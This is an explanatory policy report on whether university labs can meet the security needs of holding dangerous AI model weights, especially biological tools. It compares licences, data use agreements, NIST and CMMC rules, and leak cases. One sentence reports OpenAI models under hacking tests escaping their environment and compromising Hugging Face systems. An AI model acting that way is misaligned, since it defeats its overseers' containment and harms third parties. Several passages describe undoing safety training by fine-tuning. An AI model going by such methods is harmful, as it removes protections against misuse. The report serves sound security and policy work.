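# Whether academic labs can meet the security requirements for holding sensitive model weights

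## Restricted model weights and the university labs that would hold them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A developer runs examples through a network and adjusts millions or billions of these numbers until the outputs are good enough. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone with those files, the model's code and suitable hardware can run the model. The developers of the strongest models keep the weights to themselves and let the public use the models over the internet, while other developers publish theirs. Developers share restricted weights only with recipients they have approved, because the model could help someone do serious harm. University researchers are natural candidates, since they study how such models work and where they fail. Schemes that give them a copy assume that a university can prevent theft and unauthorized sharing. Few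 people have written about that assumption directly, and most of the evidence on it comes from other kinds of sensitive material.

The potential harm is mostly biological or digital. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several AI companies released new general-purpose models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Specialised biological tools, trained on protein or genome data, raise a narrower concern. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of a tool that predicts how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. These predictions help vaccine designers, but someone else could use them to design a worse virus.

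### What a copy gives its holder

A model has three separable parts: code, training data and weights. The code alone gives the model's design but nothing it has learned. A competent person with the code and training data can rebuild the model if they can pay for the computing. Anyone with the code and weights already has the finished model, so Carter and Butchello treat the weights as the critical point for managing access.

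Safeguards do little to restrain someone who holds a model's weights. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or add filters that screen users' prompts and the model's responses. Whoever holds the weights can leave out the filters and undo the trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing than training from scratch, according to NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which studied openly released weights. People also get round the safeguards of models they can't download, through clever prompting or the developer's own fine-tuning services, but the developer can see what they are doing and cut them off. It can't do either when someone runs a copy on their own machines.

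The developer also cannot take back a leaked copy. If a platform removes the file, people who have already downloaded it can share it by other means, such as BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users and so has no central server to shut down. NTIA notes that legal takedown requests are more effective for very large models, because these tend to need commercial data centres. That helps less with biological tools, some of which are small. For example, the weights of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, are a single file of about one gigabyte, according to Boston University's instructions for its researchers.

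### Three ways to give a researcher access

Hosted access lets researchers use a model without receiving a copy of it. They usually connect through an API, an interface that lets their software send inputs to the model and receive outputs. The host can log queries, investigate unusual patterns and close accounts. Some hosts also let users fine-tune the model without seeing the weights.

A second way is to let the researcher download the weights under terms. The researcher then has everything, and the keeper has a promise.

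The third way is to have researchers use the model at the site that holds it. Carter and Butchello interviewed staff at a US national laboratory that builds AI tools for biodefence. The laboratory plans to share its generative design systems with vetted collaborators, including academic labs. For its most sensitive systems, which feed experimental results back into the models, outsiders would have to work inside its buildings under direct supervision. Another national laboratory is more restrictive with its detailed epidemic model of the United States. Its own staff run the scenarios that federal agencies request and then brief the agencies on the results. That group told the interviewers that this closed arrangement had made its work hard to publish. How much research a person can do without a copy of the model is disputed.

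Carter and Butchello offer the most developed proposal for choosing between hosted use and download. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, published it in January 2026. The proposal covers only biological AI tools. A developer assigns each tool one of four risk levels, and that level determines who may have the tool and in what form.

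| Risk level | Example | Full model, weights included | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
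| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Above the lowest level, anyone requesting the weights must pass the checks that hosted users face one level higher. At level 2, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and an institutional affiliation. At level 3, it also verifies identity, for example by video call or government ID, and looks for publications or other signs that the applicant belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, it also reviews the project, through grant documents, evidence of institutional support or a conversation with a colleague who knows the plans.

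None of these checks covers the computer that will hold the weights, so a researcher could pass them all and keep a level 4 model on an unencrypted laptop. Carter and Butchello mention cybersecurity requirements once, in a list of matters that a hosting platform could help developers settle, and they don't say what those requirements should be. The nearest thing to a rule for recipients is the licence. At levels 3 and 4 it should forbid any further sharing, and they suggest requiring a real signature instead of a click. Such a ban restrains honest recipients but doesn't protect the weights from theft. They also suggest, as an option, keeping the weights on protected infrastructure from which nobody can export them, though that is really a form of hosting.

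The omission probably arose because the framework adapts its checks from the way synthetic DNA companies screen customers, where the main worry is who the buyer is. For dangerous orders, though, those companies often also request a signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. The framework has no equivalent, such as a signature from the person responsible for the university's information security. A developer could add one, since the framework presents its guidance as a starting point for others to adapt.

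### Receiving weights and making them

University labs already receive model weights under terms of use, and AlphaFold 3 is the best-documented case. Anyone may download the code. To get the weights, a researcher at a university or other non-commercial organisation fills in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form with their name, organisational email address, Google account and country, and the organisation's name and website. The form has no field for how or where the applicant will store the file. Google DeepMind approves requests at its sole discretion and aims to reply within two or three business days, according to *AlphaFold 3*, the page that accompanies the code. Recipients may share the weights inside their organisation under the terms, but not outside it. Each file carries an identifier tied to the request, so Google could trace a leaked copy to the person who requested it.

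AlphaFold 3 is an imperfect example of restricted weights. Data Phoenix reported that Google DeepMind's earlier decision to offer the model only through a website was, by the company's own account, partly commercial, and a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses the model. The procedure is still useful to study because it shows what a large developer does in practice when it wants to give weights only to academics.

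Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) is a newer, looser licence for a model that interprets the regulatory code in DNA. A lab may share the weights with other non-commercial organisations if it passes along the terms, and it must delete every copy if Google ends its right to use them. The terms contain no clause on how the recipient must protect the files. That is reasonable for a model that Google evidently doesn't consider dangerous, but anyone drafting terms for a dangerous model would have to write the security clauses from scratch.

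A lab can also make the weights itself. In 2023, researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA, a language model from Meta, into a chatbot named Alpaca. They took it offline soon after release because it gave false and troubling answers (letter from the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). Although nobody considered Alpaca a weapons risk, it shows how easily a university group can turn a model it has received into a new one.

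A lab that trains a dangerous model itself needs no supplier's approval and signs no terms, and it may not notice that the model has become dangerous. Carter and Butchello list training on new experimental data, especially data on pathogens, among the features that raise a tool's risk, and university biology labs routinely produce new experimental data. A group could fine-tune a harmless public model on its own measurements and end up with one at level 3 or 4. The framework leaves developers to assess the level themselves, and academic developers often lack the money, staff and infrastructure to manage access afterwards.

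### LLaMA and later leaks

The closest precedent for giving weights to approved researchers is Meta's LLaMA, announced on 24 February 2023 in sizes up to 65 billion weights. Meta offered downloads case by case, under a non-commercial research licence, to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. About a week later, someone posted a torrent, a small file for downloading the model through BitTorrent, on the message board 4chan, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Meta sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline. By then, people on 4chan were reporting that they had the model running on their own machines, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

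It remains unclear who leaked the model. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) identifies the poster only by the pseudonym "llamanon". Meta told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", which could mean that an impostor obtained the weights or that an approved person passed them on. Nothing in these accounts points to a university. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, writing for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, by what criteria, and what safeguards it had used to stop the model from spreading. They called the protections "seemingly minimal" and asked whether Meta had considered hosted access instead. The episode is good evidence that approval alone doesn't contain a popular model, though it is weak evidence about university security.

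A second leak has a clearer source. In January 2024 a model called "Miqu" appeared online, and VentureBeat reported speculation that it came from the French company Mistral. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an older model, in a statement that TechBriefly (2024) reproduces. The copy was quantised (stored with less precise numbers, which makes the file smaller) and watermarked. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify whose copy it was, but it didn't prevent the leak. The leaker was an insider, a person with legitimate access, at an organisation that Mistral had chosen to trust. A university lab holding restricted weights would also be a trusted organisation whose insiders could leak them.

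The incidents of 2026 are mostly of other kinds, and it is easy to confuse them with stolen weights:

- In March a packaging error at Anthropic exposed some 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Source code is not weights.
- In April Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had limited to about 40 companies, through a contractor's systems. A security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The outsiders had got into a hosted model, which the keeper can close to them.
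- In July OpenAI models under test for hacking ability got out of their test environment and reportedly compromised systems at Hugging Face, a site that distributes many of the field's published weights. The incident is on the AI Incident Database's *hugging face* page.
- In September US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. Distillation requires no access to the weights, so hosting a model doesn't fully protect its capabilities either.

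As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of restricted weights leaking from a university. I would not read much into that on its own, because few universities hold any, and an owner may never find out that a thief has copied a file.

### Who runs the computers in a university

A company that receives weights usually has one security department with authority over every machine, but universities rarely do. Their arrangements vary, though most have computers at four levels.

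The principal investigator, the academic who leads the group and is responsible for its projects, buys the lab's own machines with grant money, and often a doctoral student looks after them. Some departments run their own servers, with one or two administrators who report to the head of department. A research computing centre runs the shared cluster, a large computer that many groups use at once. Central IT runs the campus network, email and user accounts, and the university's chief information security officer usually works there and writes the security policy.

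Each of these levels has limited authority over the others. The principal investigator can tell students what to do, but not the cluster's staff. The research computing centre can suspend accounts and set rules for its own machine, but not for a workstation in someone's lab. Central IT can typically disconnect a computer from the network, but that is a blunt measure. It seldom has the staff to configure each lab's equipment, and it doesn't decide which projects a professor takes on. The security officer and the professor often have no common superior below the provost or president.

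Several universities leave researchers to obtain the AlphaFold 3 weights themselves. At Boston University, each person who wants to run the model on the shared cluster must request a personal copy and store it in a home or project directory. Google's form asks whether the applicant will give other researchers in the organisation access, for example on a central cluster, and the university instructs applicants to answer no. Computing staff can't help with the form or appeal a refusal. The University of Münster's *AlphaFold* page has nearly the same text, and the University of Hong Kong also requires one copy for each user. Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* instructions explain that the centre supplies the software and reference data but leaves the weights to users so that they understand the legal limits. The University of Manchester's *Alphafold 3* page says users must declare that they accept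 the terms, then obtain the weights from Google DeepMind. The University of York instead has researchers complete a form and automatically adds them to an access group on the cluster within 24 hours, according to its *AlphaFold 3* page.

A university may be barely aware that one of its researchers has accepted terms for model weights on its behalf. Under the Google DeepMind terms for AlphaGenome, a person who uses the weights confirms that they have authority, "either explicitly or implicitly", to accept on behalf of their organisation. A postdoc can do this without telling the contracts office.

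These arrangements are reasonable for AlphaFold 3, where the main risk is a breach of a commercial restriction. They would divide responsibility badly for dangerous weights because, in every example except York, the researcher makes the promise to the developer, but staff who have promised the developer nothing control the cluster.

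## What data use agreements require of a university

Universities have long faced the same division of responsibility with medical, genomic and defence data. The supplier usually requires a data use agreement, a contract stating who may use the data, for what purpose and under which safeguards. An official who can bind the university signs it along with the researcher, so the agreement also binds the institution that employs the people who run the cluster.

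Two American agreements contain most of the usual clauses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires researchers to accept a Data Use Certification before downloading human genomic data from its controlled-access repositories, such as dbGaP. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal health insurance agency, has a standard agreement for files of patients' insurance claims. Both agreements are meant to protect patients and research volunteers. Model weights are restricted for other reasons, but the practical problem is much the same, because a supplier hands over a file that anyone could copy.

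### From named users to destruction

NIH grants data access to a named principal investigator, whose application must also name an IT director who can vouch for the institution's systems. Students and staff whom the investigator directly supervises may use the data under the same approval. NIH records the investigator's name, the institution and the research purpose but doesn't track individual users, according to the University of Kentucky's *Extracted Questions and Answers from NIH Security Best Practices*, a collection of officials' answers from two webinars. Those records therefore wouldn't show which doctoral students had handled a file. CMS also requires the university to name a custodian, who is responsible for the security arrangements.

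The purpose clause limits use of the data to one project. An NIH committee reads a short statement of the planned research and checks that it fits what the DNA donors consented to. A researcher who later wants to use the data differently has to apply again.

Rules on where the data may be stored vary widely. CMS files must stay at the custodian's site unless the university gets written approval to move them. The National Center for Education Statistics, which licenses sensitive files on pupils and schools, has traditionally been stricter, requiring a stand-alone computer in a locked room. NIH allows both university machines and commercial clouds if they meet the same security standard. Its rule covers every system that downloads, processes, accesses, transmits or stores the data, so it applies to a professor's desktop that opens the files, even if the only permanent copy is on the cluster.

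Agreements tend to cite an outside standard for encryption and logging. NIH uses NIST SP 800-171, which the US government wrote to protect sensitive but unclassified information on other organisations' systems. NIH officials said in the webinar that encryption must comply with FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic software and hardware, so putting a password on a zip file is probably not enough.

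The ban on onward transfer is stricter than many academics expect. A collaborator at another university needs separate approval through their own institution. An investigator who changes jobs can't take the data along, and must close the project at the old university and submit a new request from the new one. The ban also covers data that researchers create by processing or analyzing the original data. NIH officials said that "all types of derived data are protected", and gave the example of SNPs, the single-letter differences in DNA that researchers extract from a genome.

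CMS requires incidents to be reported within an hour. NIH gives "developers" 24 hours to report a breach of the terms or an unauthorized release, and three more business days for a follow-up, according to the *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) from COGR, an association of research universities. Developers are the people who build or maintain the repositories. For ordinary researchers, the webinar answers mention only "timely reporting" and refer to the agreement for the procedure.

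Agencies also reserve the right to check compliance. CMS may send inspectors to the custodian's site, and the education statistics agency may send them unannounced. NIH relies mainly on the university's own statements.

At the end of the project, CMS requires the university to destroy the files and certify in writing that it did. NIH also requires destruction but lets an institution keep an encrypted copy of the minimum data needed to comply with its own record-keeping policy. An agency cannot confirm from the certificate that every copy is gone, and the person who signs it relies on the lab to remember where it put the copies.

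### What is in NIST SP 800-171

Most of the technical requirements in these agreements come from Special Publication 800-171, published by NIST, the US standards institute. It covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that isn't classified but that rules require officials to protect. Revision 2, from 2020, has 110 requirements grouped into 14 families.

| Family | Requirements | One of them, in plain words |
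|---|---|---|
| Access control | 22 | Give each account only the access its holder needs |
| Awareness and training | 3 | Teach staff to recognise signs of an insider threat |
| Audit and accountability | 9 | Keep logs that trace actions to individual users |
| Configuration management | 9 | Control which programs can run |
| Identification and authentication | 11 | Ask for more than a password at login |
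| Incident response | 3 | Test the plan for handling a breach |
| Maintenance | 6 | Supervise repair staff who lack clearance for the data |
| Media protection | 9 | Wipe or destroy disks before disposal or reuse |
| Personnel security | 2 | Screen people before giving them access |
| Physical protection | 6 | Escort visitors |
| Risk assessment | 3 | Scan systems for known weaknesses |
| Security assessment | 4 | Write and update a system security plan |
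| System and communications protection | 16 | Block network traffic unless a rule allows it |
| System and information integrity | 7 | Correct software flaws promptly |

Most requirements are a single sentence long but difficult to apply. The login requirement, for example, is multifactor authentication, which means that users prove their identity with a password plus something else, such as a code from a phone. It applies to administrators at all times and to ordinary users who connect over a network, which on a research cluster is nearly everyone. The computing centre therefore has to find every way in, including an old file-transfer service that one group still uses and scripts that log in at night to fetch data from a sequencing machine. The scripts can't supply a code from a phone, so someone has to redesign that connection.

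NIST's companion guide for assessors breaks the 110 requirements into 320 smaller points. Assessors check them by reading documents, interviewing staff and testing the systems, so a university with a written policy that nobody follows should fail at the interview or testing stage.

In a system security plan, the university draws a boundary around the computers that handle the sensitive information, describes their connections to other systems and explains how it meets each requirement. Universities prefer a small boundary, because one around the whole campus would impose the requirements on thousands of machines. NIH permits a small boundary because its rule applies only to the systems that hold the data. At the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, researchers whose defence projects must meet the 110 requirements will have to move into a new secure enclave, a separate computing environment with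 its own access rules, according to Washburn (2026).

Few organisations meet every requirement at first. They list each gap in a plan of action, with how and when they will close it. An entry might record that the cluster lacks multifactor authentication for file transfers, that the operations manager will add it by March, and that until then only campus addresses can connect. This is an honest way to run a security programme, but its value depends on whether anybody enforces the dates.

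Revision 3 appeared in May 2024 with 97 requirements, fewer than Revision 2 but not less work, because NIST merged many of the old requirements into longer ones. NIST also added families for planning, acquiring systems and services, and supply chain risk. Many requirements in Revision 3 contain blanks, such as how long an account may stay idle before the system disables it. The agency that imposes the standard can fill them in; otherwise the university chooses its own values. The University of Kentucky says NIH accepts either revision, while the Defense Department still uses Revision 2. A contract for model weights that cited only "NIST SP 800-171" would leave unclear which revision applies and, if it is Revision 3, who sets the values.

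### NIH asks, and the university answers

Since 25 January 2025, NIH has required everyone who holds controlled-access data to follow NIST SP 800-171, regardless of who funds the research (NIH, 2024). The standard replaced much looser security guidance for genomic researchers. NIH asks users to attest that their institution complies, so it relies on the institution's own statement rather than an outside assessment. Foreign users who can't align with the NIST standard may attest to its international counterparts, ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002.

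Universities asked for more time. According to COGR, NIH refused to move the date but softened the requirement. An institution may deviate from the standard if it has put controls in place to the best of its ability and has a plan of action for the rest. At a minimum, it must assess its systems against the standard and write the plan, but it doesn't have to send the plan to NIH. There is no fixed deadline for carrying out the plan, and officials at the webinars asked only that institutions avoid "unreasonable delay".

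The attestation can be a tick box in the data request, which the principal investigator and the institution's signing official both confirm. Either may know little about the cluster, since the investigator may be a geneticist and the signing official handles grants. COGR advised universities to bring researchers, grants staff and IT staff together before anyone signs, which suggests it didn't expect them to do so unprompted. If a researcher attests without checking, NIH may treat this as an incident and work with the institution to fix it. Misleading statements could lead to compliance action against both the researcher and the institution.

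A university can therefore truthfully attest to NIH while failing to meet many of the requirements. A lab without multifactor authentication and a lab with an out-of-date training record could give the same answer. That may be a sensible trade-off for genomic data, where refusing every imperfect institution would stop a lot of medical research, but the owner of restricted weights would want to know which requirements were missing.

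The rule binds people who obtain data from the listed repositories but not those who generate data, such as a university's sequencing facility. If the same terms were applied to model weights, they would not cover a lab that trained a dangerous model itself.

### The Defense Department's certification, and its suspension

The Defense Department has tried to check the same 110 requirements more rigorously. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, has for years required its contractors, including universities, to meet them when handling CUI. For most of that time contractors assessed themselves, and US prosecutors have accused some universities of misreporting the results. The department introduced a programme to check compliance, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), in 2020 and later simplified it. The rule establishing the current programme took effect on 16 December 2024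 (Federal Register, 2025), and a second rule began bringing it into contracts on 10 November 2025.

CMMC has three levels. Level 1 covers basic safeguards for routine contract information, Level 2 follows NIST SP 800-171, and Level 3 covers highly sensitive projects. Level 2 comes in two forms, one in which the contractor assesses itself and one in which it hires an accredited private assessor, or C3PAO.

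Both forms of Level 2 assessment use a score. A contractor starts at 110 and loses one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance, so a very poor system can score below zero. A contractor with at least 88 points can pass conditionally and has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements, but it can't postpone the important ones, such as multifactor authentication. A senior official must also affirm compliance every year. Even without an outside assessor, Level 2 is stricter than NIH's rule, which has no minimum score and no fixed date for closing gaps.

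The Department of Defense (DoD) was due to extend outside certification to more new contracts from 10 November 2026, but on 13 July 2026 it suspended that phase and kept self-assessment in force. The DoD chief information officer's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* requires programme managers to ask only for self-assessments, and to remove the outside certification requirement from open solicitations and, later, from existing contracts. The government will still carry out some assessments itself, and the older contract clause still applies.

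The department blamed cost. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, as saying that CMMC created "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens", especially for small businesses. Assessor capacity was also a problem. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had found that the department relied on private assessors without documenting what it would do if there were too few of them.

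Davies said in September that the task force reviewing the programme had received more than 1,100 responses and over 10,000 pages, and that more than half of the respondents favoured the pause and some reform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. She also objected to certification on principle, because it checks a system at one moment while attackers keep changing their methods. In her words, "Compliance doesn't equal security." That is a fair criticism of a three-year certificate, but it applies at least as strongly to the three-year self-assessments that the suspension leaves in place.

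The assessors asked how the department will now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies conceded that it still had to resolve this. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and has an obvious interest in the outcome, supported reducing duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretation but defended the private, market-based model. The responses weaken the case that the outside check is the main expense. According to *CMMC Pause*, an account of the reporting by the security firm Hive Systems, respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needs protection. Contractors pay for most of these whether or not an assessor visits.

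In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems says these include clearer guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, credit for work done under other security frameworks, a move to Revision 3 and possibly a narrower restart of the suspended phase. The department had not approved any of these options. It appears to have announced no decision by early December 2026, although the review was meant to last 60 days.

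*EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, the association for technology in higher education, asked the department for more flexible requirements and better access to its compliance experts. The University of Nebraska has continued to prepare. By September it had completed its self-assessments, was running mock assessments with outside experts and was arranging to hire a C3PAO, Washburn writes. An owner of weights could still require outside certification before supplying them to a university, but it can't assume that defence contracts will have led many universities to get certified.

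### The same clauses for a weights file

Suppose a developer wants to send a dangerous biological model to a university lab for a two-year study of how the model's safeguards fail. The illustrative clauses below are adapted from the agreements above.

1. **Signatures.** The principal investigator, an official who can bind the university and the head of the computing centre that will store the weights all sign.
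2. **Users.** Only people on the attached list may reach the weights. The list includes system administrators. The university removes anyone who leaves the project on the day they leave.
3. **Purpose.** The lab may run the model, examine its internal workings and fine-tune it for the attached project, and for nothing else.
4. **Place.** The weights stay on the machines identified in the system security plan. Nobody puts them on a laptop or a portable drive.
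5. **Encryption and logging.** The university encrypts the weights in storage and in transit. It records each time anyone opens or copies the file, and keeps those records where the lab can't alter them.
6. **Transfer.** Nobody gives covered material to a person who isn't on the list, including colleagues at the same university.
7. **Incidents.** The university tells the developer within 24 hours of suspecting a loss, before it has finished investigating.
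8. **Audit.** The developer receives the current plan of action and may send an assessor.
9. **End.** The university deletes all covered material within 30 days and certifies that it has done so.

Most of a data use agreement's requirements carry over easily to model weights, because computing staff already know how to restrict access to a file. The first clause deals with a problem that the AlphaFold 3 arrangements leave open, where the researcher makes a promise that other people have to keep. The purpose clause needs more detail than usual, because removing a model's safeguards would look like misuse in most contracts but is the experiment here. Encryption gives limited protection, since the machine must ordinarily decrypt the weights into memory to run the model, and an administrator with full control of that machine may be able to copy them from there. Whether these controls would stop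 an attack depends on who might try to steal the model.

The hard part of drafting the agreement is defining "covered material". The term clearly includes the file that the developer sends, and it should also include any copy in another format or at lower numerical precision. The leaked Mistral model was a quantised copy, so a definition limited to identical files would not have covered it.

**Checkpoints** are snapshots that a training program saves so that a crash doesn't erase its progress. One fine-tuning run can leave dozens, each a complete working model. The program often writes them to temporary storage automatically, and the cluster's backup system may then copy them to places the researcher doesn't know about. Finding every copy two years later is much harder than deciding that the agreement covers them, so the agreement should require the lab to save checkpoints in one listed directory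 and the computing centre to exclude that directory from general backups.

The definition should also cover fine-tuned versions, including those the lab believes it has made safe, because someone else may be able to reverse the change with a little more training. It has to include partial files too. Researchers often fine-tune by training an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts the original model and is useless without it. They can also publish only the numerical differences between their version and the original, as some groups did with LLaMA in 2023. This kept Meta's weights from people who didn't already have them, but anyone who did could reconstruct the fine-tuned model. If the original model is public and the lab's training makes it dangerous, a thief needs only the adapter.

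**Distilled models** are harder to handle. A lab that trains a second model on the first one's outputs may reproduce the dangerous ability without copying any weights. NIH's approach of protecting all derived data would cover that second model, but it would also cover models that pose no real weapons risk. For example, a student might use the restricted model to label 500 proteins as stable or unstable and train a simple classifier on the labels. A better definition would cover any model that was trained on the restricted model's outputs and can do the task for which the developer restricted the original. The contract must then name who tests for that ability and treat the new model as covered until the testing is finished.

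An agreement for model weights can't restrict every published output, or the lab could publish nothing. For patient data, CMS bars researchers from publishing any table cell that describes ten or fewer patients, a rule any student can apply. No such threshold works for a biological model, since even one designed viral sequence could be dangerous, so a person has to check the outputs. The developer has the knowledge to review a manuscript, but it may dislike a paper showing that its safeguards fail. A fair clause would give the developer a fixed period, say 30 days, to object, and only to details that would help someone cause harm. An independent biosafety reviewer would settle disputes.

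The destruction clause should follow the genomic model, except that the university should not keep a copy of the weights. NIH lets universities keep a minimal encrypted copy of genomic data because other scientists may need to check the work. The developer can preserve the exact version of the model that the lab used, copy any fine-tuned versions before the lab deletes them, and grant access to anyone who wants to repeat the study. The university then needs to keep only its code, logs and results.

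## Four views on whether a university lab should hold such weights

Writers in neighbouring fields give four different answers to whether a developer should offer a university lab such an agreement at all. Some think very few places should hold weights, which would rule out a university. Others would trust a university that has a secure enclave. A third group would let researchers use a model without giving them a copy. University computing staff object to the security rules themselves, which they say fit academic work badly.

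Most of the authors were writing about the security of AI companies, data on pathogens, outside testing of commercial models, or defence contracts, not about universities that hold weights. Some of their arguments apply to universities better than others, and some authors hold more than one of the views.

### Weights belong in very few places

The case against universities holding dangerous weights rests on what security specialists have written for AI companies. None of these specialists seems to have said outright that universities shouldn't hold such weights. But they describe what it takes to protect a model from a capable thief, and a university lab has very little of it.

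RAND, an American research institute, wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) for the security teams of leading AI companies. It calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a company's work, because a thief gets the benefit of all the data, computing and research that went into the model, and can then misuse the model almost without restraint. RAND grades protection in five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each level should stop.

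Weights have one great security advantage over research ideas because they can stay in one place. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report about protecting such ideas, observes that a company can keep weights on secured servers, whereas ideas also leak through documents, conversations and screens that someone happens to see.

Each extra copy reduces this advantage. Suppose ten universities each hold a copy, and each copy has a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of leaking in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks that year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Over five years it is about 64 per cent. A single leak is enough to lose control of the weights, since nobody can recall a leaked copy.

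The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the highest security level, describes a very strict form of central storage. An organisation keeps its weights in isolated networks called weight enclaves. Each enclave is in a single building and has no network link to any other enclave. Only authorised software runs there, and a cap limits how much data can leave over the network. Larger transfers go out on encrypted physical media. Researchers study a model's internal workings inside the enclave. A university could in principle meet these requirements, but it is hard to imagine many campuses running such an enclave.

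The other half of the case against holding such weights is that strong security interferes with what universities largely exist to do, which is to teach, publish and let people from different groups and countries work together. RAND says the higher security levels for research ideas require "substantial restrictions on ordinary research practices". EDUCAUSE's *CMMC and Fundamental Research* objected in 2020 to applying even CMMC Level 1 to basic research, whose results scientists often mean to share. EDUCAUSE was defending universities against security rules for research data, not suggesting that they shouldn't hold weights. Still, if secrecy harms open research, that is a reason to keep secret material off campus.

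One reply is that AI companies don't meet the standard either. Lisa Thiergart said in *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, that the leading AI labs were not safe from a state that made them a priority target. Thiergart's example was an engineer who had left Google with more than 500 documents on chip design. If the standard is protection against states, both the companies and the universities fail it. People who favour central storage accept that the companies fall short. RAND, for example, called for investment well beyond what companies seemed likely to make. Poor security at the companies is also a weak reason to make more copies of the weights.

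In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that tighter security can hinder research. If a company lets fewer employees access the weights, some people will find it harder to contribute, and if it also divides up knowledge of its models, fewer people will look at each part. Brundage thinks companies could reduce these problems by investing in security research together. His argument concerns a company's own staff, but shutting out universities would hinder research more, because it would exclude people who don't answer to the developer.

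### Trusting a university enclave

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, make the most direct case for letting academics download restricted weights in *Beyond the Binary*. They would let developers publish most advanced general-purpose models. When a model is too dangerous to publish but has clear scientific value, they suggest allowing downloads "only to credentialed researchers". Their precedents are dbGaP, a genomic repository, and UK Biobank, which holds volunteers' health and genetic data. They say both admit only trusted users and hold them to security standards.

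dbGaP is a less reassuring precedent than they suggest, because NIH relies on the institution's own attestation. Özcan and colleagues also don't say what kind of computer should hold the download.

Some universities could offer a good secure environment for such weights. Slides published by COGR (2025) describe one at Johns Hopkins University, built for medical data. It has 201 computing nodes and 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which companies have used to train large language models. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so together they could hold about five terabytes, thousands of times the size of the AlphaFold 3 weights. A rich university, at least, has the equipment. The slides label the environment as compliant with NIST standards and with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but this is the university's own description of a system for patient data.

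One person whom Carter and Butchello interviewed described biological AI tools as simply a condensed form of their training data. If so, a lab that is fit to hold dangerous pathogen data is fit to hold a model trained on it. But condensing the data changes the risk, because a thief can copy a small file faster than a large collection and gets a working tool without having to train one. Most of the sensitive data on campuses is also less dangerous than pathogen data. A leak of patients' genomes violates their privacy but doesn't help anyone design a virus.

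A less discussed argument for university enclaves is that a university lab might train a dangerous model itself. If universities could not hold such weights, the lab would have to hand the model over, and somebody would have to decide who should receive it. An enclave on the same campus would at least give the lab somewhere to put the model on the day it discovers the problem.

Experience with defence and genomic data shows that universities can work under security rules. It is weaker evidence that they could stop someone determined to steal a particular file, and a dangerous model might attract more capable thieves than a typical genomic dataset does. Özcan and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by accepting that some models may become too capable for any form of release, and that withholding these from most of the world may be the safest course. For less capable models, they also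 recommend sandboxes, where researchers can work with a model without access to the raw weights.

### Letting researchers use a model without a copy

Özcan and colleagues treat sandboxes as a supplement, but Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would make something similar the rule for the most dangerous models. They sort AI systems into three tiers: open models for teaching, more capable ones for research, and frontier systems. Registered researchers might download some of the middle-tier models. Vetted organisations would use frontier systems through a hosted interface or under a supervised access agreement. A system's tier depends on its autonomy and field of use as well as its general ability, and Toh and Jain count biological design as a high-consequence field. A small biological model could therefore end up in the same tier as the largest language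 models.

Their main reason is that a host can still repair a safeguard or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta language model, with less than $200 of computing.

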